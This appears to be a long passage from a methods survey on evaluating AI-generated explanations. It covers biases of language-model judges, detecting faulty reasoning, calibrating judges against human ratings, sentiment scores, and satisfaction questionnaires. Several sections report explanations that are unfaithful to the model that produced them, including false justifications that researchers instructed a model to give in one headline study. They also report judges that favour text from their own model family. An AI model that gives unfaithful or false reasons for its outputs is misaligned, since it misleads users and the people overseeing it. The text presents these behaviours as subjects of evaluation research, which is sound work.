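An evaluator can test directly for length bias by padding an explanation with sentences that add nothing and checking whether its score rises. If it does, the evaluator can set a word limit or compare only explanations of similar length. Asking the judge to reward brevity can create the opposite bias. In Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, the conciseness score favoured very short answers and sometimes conflicted with the other scores.

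That study used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain 91 failures by software agents in two simple games, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft. GPT-5 then scored the 678 explanations on six properties, including correctness, which it judged by comparison with a human-written explanation.

When one experiment removed the name of the spacecraft game and disguised the data, GPT-5's and Llama's explanations scored higher for helpfulness but lower for correctness. Without the human-written explanation as a reference, an evaluator might have seen only the gain in helpfulness.

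Tone has a similar effect. In Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, GPT-4.1-mini judged explanations from several recommenders, one of which offered everyone the most popular items. A fixed template could say only that the item was popular, which was true. Other explanations, written in the voice of a critic, connected the item to the user's tastes, which the recommender had ignored. The judge saw the user's profile, the item and the explanation. These are the average scores out of 5 for music recommendations:

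| | Popularity template | Critic's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 1.97 | 4.36 |
| Transparency | 1.01 | 3.40 |
| Satisfaction | 1.97 | 4.36 |
| Accuracy | 2.76 | 4.62 |

"Accuracy" here meant consistency with the user's known preferences, so an invented personal reason could score well. The transparency scores are harder to defend, because the template gave the real reason for the recommendation and received almost the lowest possible mark. Telling the judge how the recommender worked might have prevented this. The study had no human raters, so we cannot tell whether people would have made the same mistake.

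Judges may also favour text from their own model family. GPT-5's explanations got the highest scores on most properties in the game study, but GPT-5 was also the judge. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge the problem. One of them checked all the scores and found them mostly reliable, but one person could easily miss a small bias. Oshchepkov and Tommasel's judge likewise gave higher scores to GPT-4.1-mini's explanations when the models writing them had information about the user. When the models had none, it scored Llama's music explanations 0.23 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, so any bias towards its own text did not always determine which model scored higher.

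The simplest way to avoid a judge's bias towards its own model family is to use a judge from a family that isn't being compared. Two judges, one from each family, can also measure the bias if each rates both families' explanations. Suppose judge A gives its own family 4.5 and family B 4.0, while judge B gives family A 4.2 and its own family 4.3. Family A leads by 0.5 with judge A and trails by 0.1 with judge B. If both judges are equally biased, family A's real lead is the average, 0.2, and each judge's bias shifts the difference by 0.3 towards its own family.

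### Detecting faulty reasoning

A judge is more likely to detect a fault that is visible in the text. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 worked maths solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous one. Three judges looked for the fault, first by assessing the single step with the steps before it and then by reading the whole solution. The table gives the share of faulty items each judge flagged, followed by the share of sound items it wrongly flagged.

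| Judge | Single step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% / 11% | 89% / 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% / 30% | 88% / 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% / 10% | 94% / 40% |

The high detection rates come with many false alarms. If 10 of 100 solutions contain a fault, o4-mini will flag about 9 of those 10, along with 36 of the 90 sound ones, so only one flag in five will be right. Even when a solution did contain a fault, the judges identified the faulty step only 56% to 68% of the time.

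Missing steps were even harder for the judges to detect. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still gave an average completeness score of about 3 out of 4, so a text that reads smoothly can evidently pass for complete.

These tests assess the logic of the written reasoning, which can be bad without being unfaithful. Some papers nevertheless use "faithfulness" to mean a property of the written reasoning itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if it contains all the relevant information and is consistent with the final answer. It used OpenAI's o3 as the judge and checked o3's judgments mainly by comparing them with those of other judges on 16 outputs.

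Planted hints provide a closer test of faithfulness, because the judge only has to decide whether the reasoning discloses a known influence. The classifiers that Young compared still disagreed badly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search backed by three other language models gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance:

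$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx 0.06$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is high in this case because the keyword method counted nearly every case as a disclosure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 883 cases only the keyword method found a disclosure, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Because the disagreement is almost all in one direction, a majority vote among more judges would not cancel it out. The rubric therefore has to define what counts as disclosure.

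### Calibrating a judge against people

If people have rated a sample of the explanations that the judge rates, an evaluator can correct for a judge that passes too many or too few. Suppose cardiologists approve or reject each explanation in a sample, and the judge passes or fails the same ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of approved explanations that it passes, say 0.9. Its specificity is the share of rejected explanations that it fails, say 0.6, so it wrongly passes 0.4 of the rejected explanations.

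The judge then rates a much larger set and passes 70% of it. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{\text{pass rate}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}-(1-\text{specificity})}=\frac{0.70-0.40}{0.90-0.40}=0.60$$

Counting cases confirms this. If the cardiologists would approve 600 of 1,000 explanations, the judge passes 540 of those 600 and 160 of the other 400, or 700 in total. The correction recovers the figure of 600 but does not identify the 160 explanations that the judge passed by mistake.

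The corrected rate is only as precise as the two rates used to calculate it. If the sample contained 40 rejected explanations, the 95% margin of error on the specificity would be about 15 points either way. Across that range, from 0.45 to 0.75, the corrected rate would rise from 43% to 69%. The two rates also apply only to the task on which the evaluator measured them. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini's false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 40% when it read whole solutions instead of single steps.

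The 60% is an estimate of how many explanations the cardiologists would approve, not how many are faithful. They would probably approve the sentence about chest pain, the ST segment and cholesterol, so the calibrated evaluator would learn to count it as a success.

Calibrating a judge for faithfulness requires labels from tests on the explained model, such as whether each explanation names the factor with the largest measured effect. A judge that sees only the text may pass faithful and unfaithful explanations at nearly the same rate. The correction divides by the difference between those two rates, so the corrected rate becomes meaningless when the difference is close to zero. The evaluator can avoid this by putting the measured effects in the prompt. If age had the largest effect, for example, the judge then only has to check whether the explanation mentions age.

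## Using sentiment scores and what they measure

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative the wording of a text is. Sentiment software scores thousands of texts in seconds and is often free, which makes it an even cheaper substitute for human ratings than a language-model judge.

Evaluators can use sentiment scores to measure the tone of an explanation's wording, to measure the tone of users' comments about it, or to check whether a recommendation's explanation matches what the user likes and dislikes. Only the last use tests the explanation's content.

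### How software turns words into a score

VADER is a widely used program that its developers designed for social media posts. It has a list of several thousand words, each with a value between −4 and +4 based on people's ratings. The program adds up the values of the listed words in a text, after adjusting for features such as "not", "very" and exclamation marks. It then scales the sum *s* to lie between −1 and 1:

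$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

A sum of +3 gives 3/√24, or about +0.61, and a sum of −3 gives about −0.61. Words not on the list add nothing. Because the program adds the values instead of averaging them, long texts tend to score closer to the ends of the scale. Four sentences that each sum to +3 would together score about +0.95, although each would score only about +0.61 on its own.

An evaluator can instead ask a language model to rate the tone. The model uses context, so it can recognise "I had to read it four times" as a complaint even though none of the words is negative. But its ratings depend on the prompt and the model version, as an LLM judge's do, whereas VADER always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can trace that score to particular words.

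Language models are usually better at judging tone than word-list tools such as VADER. Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, used survey responses from 106 people about two pieces of software, one for programming students and one that gives advice on grasshopper infestations. Each person picked five words to describe the software, and most added reasons. Three human raters scored how positive each response was. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.94 to 0.97, while VADER's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.78, depending on the survey and on how the researchers fed in the text.

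VADER did worst when it scored each word and reason separately and the researchers averaged the results. With this method, it placed 35 of the 50 programming students in the middle fifth of the scale, where the human raters had placed only 6. The raters judged only what people had written, so these comparisons show how well the software recognises tone but not whether tone is a good guide to satisfaction.

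### Scoring the explanation's own wording

Suppose a word list gives "pain" a value of −2, "worrying" −1, "good" +2, "clear" +1 and every other word 0. Here is how it would score a true but gloomy explanation and a false but cheerful one in the invented heart-disease case:

| Explanation | Sum | Score | Share of the measured effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient's age, chest pain and worrying ST segment led to the diagnosis." | −3 | −0.61 | 90% |
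| "The good news is that a clear cholesterol result led to the diagnosis." | +3 | +0.61 | 5% |

The false explanation scores much higher than the true one. Deleting "age" from the true explanation would leave its score at −0.61, although its coverage would fall from 90% to 50%. Using a language model to rate tone would not solve the problem, even if its ratings were more accurate, because an explanation's tone is not evidence of what drove the diagnosis.

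The tone of an explanation depends heavily on the decision it explains. A text about a serious illness or a refused loan has to mention unpleasant things. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, measured this connection in essay grading. They had ChatGPT and Llama 2 grade 3,352 school essays and explain each grade, then compared the explanations' VADER scores with the models' grades and those of two human raters. The table gives the correlations.

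| | Argumentative essays | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanations and its own grades | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT's explanations and human grades | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama's explanations and its own grades | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Llama's explanations and human grades | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

Both models tended to write more positive explanations for higher grades, which Kundu and Barbosa interpret as a sign that the explanations are consistent with the grades. This consistency is a reasonable minimum to expect, and a very positive explanation of a failing grade would deserve investigation. But a model could grade essays by their length, justify every grade by talking about grammar, and still match its tone to the grade. ChatGPT's grades correlated more strongly with the length of its explanations (0.45 for the argumentative essays and 0.30 for the stories) than with their tone.

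Treating sentiment as a measure of quality would also reward the more generous grader. On the argumentative essays, ChatGPT gave an average grade of 1.9 out of 6, and its explanations had an average sentiment of about −0.25. Llama's averages were 3.6 and about +0.78, but the higher sentiment is not evidence that Llama explained its grades better.

Tone can also change when the grade does not. For 65 of the argumentative essays, ChatGPT's explanation mentioned spelling mistakes without adding a word such as "several" or "numerous". The average sentiment of these explanations was −0.43, compared with −0.21 for those that did not mention spelling, but the average grade was 1.91 in both groups. The essays may have differed in other ways, but a likely reason for the lower sentiment is that the explanations contained words such as "mistakes" and "errors".

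Some differences in tone come from the model that writes the text. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 vote on 27 transport policies while playing residents of different parts of Chicago. VADER rated GPT-4o's stated reasons as positive for every community, but nearly a third of Claude's as neutral or negative. The two models had similar average preferences on taxes, fares and driver fees, but Claude's votes were more spread out. Yan and colleagues suggest that Claude's more varied tone may help to explain this spread, though they do not claim to have shown a causal link.

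### Checking a user's likes and dislikes

A recommender might explain a film choice by predicting that the viewer will love the plot but find the pace slow. If the viewer later writes a review, an evaluator can check the prediction against it. Sentiment is part of the content here, because the explanation predicts what the viewer will like.

Shimizu, Wada and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation*, turned reviews of films, restaurants and beers into a test of this kind:

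1. GPT-4o-mini condenses each review into a reference text of no more than 15 words about what the user liked and disliked.
2. A recommender writes its own explanation without seeing the review.
3. GPT-4o-mini lists the positive and negative points in both texts.
4. Each text gets a label of 0 if it has only negative points, 1 if it has both kinds, and 2 if it has only positive points.

The sentiment-matching score is the share of explanations with the same sentiment label as their reference text. In one restaurant example, the user liked the seafood and the service but disliked the wait and the prices. One system predicted delicious food, friendly staff and no dislikes, so its label was 2 instead of 1. Another system mentioned the long wait as well as the good food and service, and its label matched.

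The labels are too coarse to catch every error. Shimizu and colleagues give the example of a user who loves a film's storyline but is dissatisfied with its visual quality, paired with an explanation that reverses the two opinions. Measures based on shared words give this explanation a high score because it mentions the right topics. The sentiment-matching score also misses the error, because both texts are mixed and the pair gets a 1. Shimizu and colleagues therefore also compare the liked points in the two texts and, separately, the disliked points. The reversed explanation should score lower on that comparison.

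The best systems matched the reference label for 60% of film explanations, 57% of restaurant explanations and 67% of beer explanations. To interpret these figures, an evaluator would need to know how often a system would match by always predicting the most common label. The scores pick up differences that ordinary text similarity misses. When one system also received a prediction of the user's star rating, its sentiment-matching score for films rose from 57% to 60%, while its text similarity rose only from 0.888 to 0.889. With the user's actual rating, the sentiment-matching score rose to 65%.

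A good match shows that an explanation is right about the user, but the explanation can still be unfaithful to the recommender. For a diagnosis or a loan decision, the nearest equivalent is to check whether the text gives each factor the same sign as its measured effect or SHAP value, which doesn't require a sentiment score.

### Scoring what users write or say

No published study appears to have tested whether the sentiment of users' comments on explanations of AI decisions can measure satisfaction without a questionnaire. None appears to have tested whether the sentiment of an explanation's own wording predicts its faithfulness or its users' satisfaction, either. The evidence on sentiment and satisfaction comes from outside explanation research, mainly from studies of chatbots, simulated vehicles and business software.

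Amazon's Alexa Prize is a competition for socialbots, chatbots that hold spoken conversations on any topic. At the end of a conversation, users can rate from 1 to 5 how they feel about talking to the socialbot again. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (Kim, Levy and Liu, 2020) compares these ratings with the sentiment of what users said during the conversation. In 952 conversations, at least three people listened to each of the user's utterances and scored how positive it was in general and how satisfied the user sounded with Alexa.

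Human listeners' positivity scores, averaged over a conversation, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the user's rating, and their satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.28. The satisfaction scores account for about 8% of the variation in the rankings. In a larger set of 6,308 conversations, a computer model scored the users' words and voices, and the correlations fell to 0.19 for positivity and 0.17 for satisfaction. Kim and colleagues also asked the human listeners to guess each user's rating directly, and the correlation was only 0.22. Better software may therefore not help much, because the way people talk to a socialbot is only weakly related to how they rate it.

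*Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between sentiment scores and users' ratings. The paper describes a socialbot entered in the 2020 competition, for which Amazon supplied automatic sentiment scores based on users' speech. The average scores were unrelated to the ratings. So were the highest and lowest scores in each conversation and the scores from the last one to three turns, which the researchers tested in case those moments had shaped the rating. Cho and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because it covered only 12 days, during which users' experiences may have varied too little for the scores to reflect.

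*Sentiment Matters* (Guo, Burke and Griggs, 2025) examines the sentiment of a system's replies rather than its users' words. In the study, 50 people each talked to four versions of a simulated shared driverless vehicle, powered by GPT-3.5, and then rated how positive its replies had been. For all four versions, these ratings were the strongest predictor of how good people thought the service was, possibly in part because the measure of service quality included a question about whether communication was pleasant.

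The automatic scores were a poor substitute for the users' own ratings of positivity. Guo and colleagues scored every reply with GPT-4o-mini and with TextBlob, a word-list program, and tried five ways of summarising the scores for each conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest score in the conversation correlated best with the users' ratings, at 0.199. TextBlob's best correlation was 0.089. Choosing the best of five results makes each program look slightly better than it is. The correlations may be weak because people judged the whole experience, including whether the vehicle had refused a request, while the software scored one reply at a time.

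The closest parallel to comments on an explanation comes from the software company SAP. In *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, Loop, Bertram and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys in which people rated a product and could leave a comment. In a survey of business applications, software classified each comment as positive, mixed or negative, and an expert corrected its mistakes. The table shows the satisfaction reported by the 4,329 people who left comments.

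| Comment | Satisfied or very satisfied | Neither | Dissatisfied or very dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (665) | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Mixed (752) | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Negative (2,912) | 22% | 19% | 59% |
| All (4,329) | 40% | 17% | 43% |

A positive comment was a good sign that the person was satisfied, but a negative comment did not reliably indicate dissatisfaction. Relying on the comments alone would have greatly understated how many people were satisfied. The commenters were almost evenly divided between satisfied and dissatisfied, but only 15% of their comments were positive and 67% were negative.

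The mismatch was larger in a survey about tutorials for software developers. Of the 326 people who left a negative comment, 47% gave a 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the tutorial. People who left negative comments rated the tutorial's quality 7.25 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.40 for people who left positive comments.

### Why satisfied people write complaints

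People often comment because they want something fixed. Loop and colleagues found that positive comments mostly expressed general approval, while negative ones described specific problems, such as slow responses or an error code. In the tutorial survey, positive comments averaged 35 characters and negative ones 153. The question encouraged this because it began by asking how SAP could improve the tutorial, so even someone who liked the tutorial would write about its faults if they answered properly.

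Only about 12% of respondents commented in the tutorial survey and 7% in the application survey, and commenters in both surveys were less satisfied than respondents as a whole. Even a perfect reading of every comment would therefore suggest lower satisfaction than the full set of ratings.

Comments on explanations would probably have the same problems, and they could also reflect how users feel about the decision rather than the explanation. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may write an angry comment however good the explanation was. To test whether sentiment can stand in for satisfaction, an evaluator could ask the same users for a comment and a satisfaction rating, then compare the two separately for approved and refused applicants. If the groups were combined, the two measures could correlate strongly only because both reflected how people felt about the decision.

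Positive comments can at best show that the reader was satisfied with an explanation, not that it was complete. For example, a cardiologist could sincerely praise a heart-disease explanation that leaves out age.

### Sorting comments for people to read

Sentiment scores are easier to defend as a way of organising comments than as a measure. An evaluator with thousands of comments can use the scores to decide which to read first. A wrong score then only means that a comment is read later, and it doesn't distort a result. SAP uses sentiment this way because product teams looking for improvements usually start with the negative comments.

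In SAP's application survey, negative and mixed comments made up 85% of the total, so filtering by sentiment alone still leaves most of the comments to read. The company therefore also trained a program to label comments by topic, such as errors, performance or help. These labels are useful, but the program found 65% of the comments about errors and 54% of those about help, so a team that read only the labelled comments would miss many relevant ones.

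For explanations, more useful topics might be a missing reason, a reason the reader believes is wrong, confusing wording, and disagreement with the decision itself. A comment such as "It doesn't mention the patient's age" would be especially valuable because the evaluator could change the age and measure the effect on the decision. A word list could easily score that comment as neutral, since it contains no emotional words. An evaluator who uses a program like VADER should therefore also read a random sample of the comments scored as neutral, or have a language model sort the comments by topic.

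SAP also uses a language model to summarise comments. Early summaries gave too much weight to complaints and sometimes included claims that no user had made. The summaries improved when SAP asked for a separate one on each topic and required the model to quote the comments it was based on. Staff can then check each statement against what people wrote. SAP does not produce summaries for products with fewer than 20 comments, because so few comments may have little in common.

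## Asking users whether an explanation satisfies them

Only some users leave comments, and many of them want something fixed. A questionnaire presents the same statements to every user, which makes the answers easier to compare. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, is a common choice. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still used all eight of the scale's statements, with small changes in wording.

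### The scale and the checklist

Users fill in the scale after working with the system. They rate each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), so the total ranges from 8 to 40. The last column shows ratings that a cardiologist might give the invented heart-disease explanation, which omits age.

| The explanation... | On the goodness checklist? | Cardiologist's rating |
|---|---|---|
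| lets me understand how the system works | yes | 4 |
| is satisfying | yes | 4 |
| has enough detail | yes | 4 |
| seems complete | yes | 5 |
| tells me how to use the system | yes | 2 |
| is useful to my goals | no | 4 |
| shows me how accurate the system is | yes | 1 |
| lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | yes, in similar words | 2 |

The ratings total 26 and average 3.25, but the separate ratings are more informative. The cardiologist likes the sentence but has learned almost nothing from it about how often the system is wrong. One sentence about one diagnosis could hardly have covered that, so a low rating there may not indicate a flaw in the explanation. An evaluator should also state which version of the scale they used, because the journal version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), omits the statement about trust and has only seven statements.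 Without that statement, this cardiologist's average would be 3.43.

Independent judges, not the people who built the system, should fill in the goodness checklist by answering yes or no to seven statements. The checklist omits usefulness to the user's goals, which an outsider can't easily judge. If the judges answer yes to every statement and users still give low ratings, the explanation may be well written but answer a question the users didn't have. XAITK's guide, *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, says that data on the checklist's reliability would be useful.

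Neither instrument measures whether the explanation is true. The statement about accuracy refers to the system's accuracy, and the cardiologist can rate an explanation 5 for completeness even if it omits the most important factor.

### Evidence that the scale works

Hoffman and colleagues started with nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They summarised the answers with the content validity ratio:

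$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people, out of *N*, who consider a statement essential or useful. If 28 of 35 do, the ratio is 10.5 / 17.5 = 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum, and the averages for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. The researchers dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing.

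They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different statements go together, and for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r̄* it is roughly

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the eight statements and an average correlation of 0.71 between them. One of these figures is probably wrong, because an average correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 needs an average of only 0.43. The data also seem to be the researchers' opinions of the statements, not users' ratings of an explanation.

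In a further test, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The bad versions were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. An average of 42.75 is impossible with eight statements, so the raters may have used the original nine. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. The statements are sensible, but eight people's ratings of explanations of everyday technology provide little evidence that the scale is valid for explanations of AI decisions.

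The main alternatives are not clearly better supported. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) note in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* that the ten-item System Causability Scale has been validated only in one small medical pilot. Their own scale is for systems that give a series of explanations, such as a chatbot that answers follow-up questions. They had XAI experts rate 32 candidate statements for relevance and clarity, then used a larger pilot study to test whether the scale was consistent and distinguished better experiences from worse ones.

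### One question or several

A single question about overall satisfaction is quick to ask, but researchers can't check one answer for consistency. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports consistency scores (alphas) of at least 0.76 for the qualities it measured with several statements, but could not report one for the usability of the explanations, which it measured with a single statement.

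Several questions can still all measure the same impression. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two explanations of why a system had judged a product review to be fake or genuine. A language model wrote one explanation, and the other highlighted influential words in the review. Participants compared the explanations on six qualities. Satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, and trust correlated with support for decisions at 0.96. Mental effort correlated much less strongly with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35. Naveed and colleagues attribute the high correlations to a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer.

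Users did distinguish between the qualities they rated in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, perhaps because those qualities, which included the clarity of the explanation and the difficulty of choosing a product, were less alike. An evaluator should therefore ask several questions and check how strongly the answers correlate before interpreting them separately. If the answers barely differ, it is enough to average them into one score.

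### What satisfied people are responding to

The most detailed evidence concerns counterfactual explanations. One explanation told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. For *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, 206 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The researchers excluded ten of these people for careless answers.

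Together, the seven qualities accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, explanations rated one point higher (out of 6) for feasibility scored 0.36 points higher for satisfaction on average. The increase was also 0.36 points for trust, meaning belief that the change would bring about the desired result, and 0.17 for completeness. When the researchers left out feasibility and trust, the other five qualities still accounted for 58% of the variation, and completeness became the strongest predictor. The same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a halo effect probably inflates these percentages.

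People can judge from their own lives whether a change is feasible. Whether it would work depends on the model, so an evaluator can check by changing the input and rerunning the model. The raters had only their impression of whether the change would work, and that impression was one of the two best predictors of their satisfaction.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the highest ratings for written explanations. Its method, XAIstories, uses GPT-4 to turn the output of an explanation method into a short narrative. In the study, 66 lay people saw two narratives based on SHAP values and were asked whether each was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction. They answered yes in 93.2% of cases.

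The respondents saw the person's or team's details but not the SHAP values, so they could not check whether the narrative gave the right factors the right weight. Even visible mistakes may be easy to miss. One of the paper's sample narratives describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house", although the table above it lists the applicant as renting.

A second experiment suggests that a narrative can be convincing even when it is based on little information about the model. Eighty-two people wrote their own accounts of why a classifier had mislabelled an image, then compared them with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's account at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 had information on which part of the image changed the label once blurred, and in 66.8% when it did not.

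Martens and colleagues also tested understanding, which ratings alone could not establish. Of 68 people, 83.8% chose the best summary of a credit decision after reading a narrative, compared with 33.8% after seeing a SHAP plot. Narratives also helped people judge how a change in two features would affect the decision (64.7% correct against 48.5%), but two other questions showed no clear difference. Although 72.1% favoured the narratives for speed, the group took 10.6% longer with them on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

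### Placebo explanations

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people will accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. A placebo explanation is a similarly empty reason for an AI's decision. For the heart-disease model, it could be "The patient's details, taken together, led to this diagnosis."

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebos with informative explanations. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received an informative explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received a placebo, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third group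 received no explanation. Everyone then worked through ten test problems without explanations and filled in a questionnaire.

On the test, the informative group's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The informative group did clearly better than the placebo group, but its advantage over the group without explanations was less certain. That advantage was statistically significant for the bonus payments people earned for accuracy, but not for the error. Satisfaction with the AI agent was the same for both kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

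That result applies to a loose measure of satisfaction. Only one of its three statements mentioned explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the agent and working with it. Informative explanations received somewhat higher ratings on three statements that were more specific, such as that the explanations gave helpful insight for future problems. However, the data were too uncertain to show whether the two groups truly differed. Precise questions might detect some placebos, but this study can't confirm it.

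Placebo explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected that they would. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation will please users.

Adding a placebo group makes any satisfaction study easier to interpret. If real explanations average 4.1 out of 5 and placebos of similar length average 3.9, the content accounts for only 0.2 points. The rest comes from things the two groups share, such as the system, the task and the presence of some text.

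### Seeing one explanation or comparing several

People can be poor at rating an explanation on its own but better at comparing it with others. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who gets headline suggestions from AI assistants. Some suggestions came with no justification, and others came with different kinds, including false reasons that the researchers had told the model to give.

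Participants first rated each response separately. Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5, and the type of response made no significant difference to how sensible, useful or trustworthy participants found it. They then ranked the responses by trustworthiness and placed the false justifications below the ordinary ones.

The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary justifications may not reflect the model's reasoning either. A model that tries to give a false reason may also produce a less sensible one, and readers could rank it lower for that without knowing how the model chose the headline.

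Comparisons are more sensitive to differences, but separate ratings are closer to normal use, since a user usually sees one explanation at a time. A comparison also can't establish that either option is good enough. In Naveed and colleagues' study, participants preferred the written explanations by an average of 1.33 on a scale from −2 to +2. That result would be possible even if they thought both versions were poor. The prompt for the written version had asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation, so the preference for it on trust partly shows that the language model followed instructions. Sharma and colleagues collected separate ratings first and rankings afterwards, which gives an evaluator both kinds of evidence.

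### Experts and lay people

The choice of raters can reverse a result. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, showed 9 AI experts and 11 lay people excerpts from conversations about credit approval and diabetes risk. Each excerpt had two possible replies, one from a fixed template and one from a language model. The raters could also see the original explanation on which both replies drew. These are the average ratings for factual correctness, out of 5:

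| | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay people, template | Lay people, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Replies about SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the language model's replies less accurate overall, while lay people saw no significant difference. The experts had good reason to mark down the replies about SHAP values, because the model sometimes misread which direction of a bar favoured the applicant. Lay people noticed some of these errors too but still preferred the language model's replies. Both groups rated its replies higher for coherence, plausibility and usefulness.

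Agreement on factual correctness was barely above chance among both experts (0.02) and lay people (0.04), even though Feustel and colleagues counted only the three most consistent raters in each group. A single expert's judgment of accuracy is therefore weak evidence, and comparing the text with the SHAP table would be more reliable.

Data scientists were also harder to convince than lay people in the XAIstories surveys. They accepted 77.8% of the narratives, but some of the gap may be due to the extra information they had from seeing the SHAP values. Only 38.9% felt the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, while 91.7% expected the narratives to do this for a general audience. The 91.7% is a prediction about other people, so lay people's own answers are better evidence (79.7% agreed).

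Differences within the general public are less well established. The study of counterfactual explanations found that people with different rating patterns differed in medical background (*p* = 0.016) and machine-learning experience (*p* = 0.030). But the researchers tested six characteristics, and neither result would meet the usual corrected threshold for six tests, a *p* below about 0.008. The safest choice is to recruit the people who will read the explanations.

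### Before and after use

Ratings that people give before they see any explanations measure their expectations. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI experts how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained its decisions about abusive language. The experts then spent up to an hour reading such explanations and answered again. Usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%.

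The direction of the change is more informative than the percentages, which depend on how researchers number the answers. A fall from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 50%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would fall from 3 to 1, or 67%. The explanations came from small models that are now very old, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the study is poor evidence about current models. The experts were also hard to please. They did not consider 38.55% of the reference explanations good, although the researchers had built these from human annotations.

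A rating from before use can show whether a middling later score is a disappointment or a pleasant surprise, but it can't replace the later rating. Ratings from after use may be biased by how well the task went. In the pension study, participants saw their errors and bonuses before rating their satisfaction with the practice session, and those who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied (the correlation between error and satisfaction was −0.39). Asking once right after the explanation and again at the end would help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of how well the task went.

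### Self-reported trust

Questionnaires often include a statement such as "I trust this assistant". Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking one set of trust questions, about whether a system is predictable, reliable and efficient, only after people have used the system for a while. Someone who has just read their first explanation has little basis for answering them.

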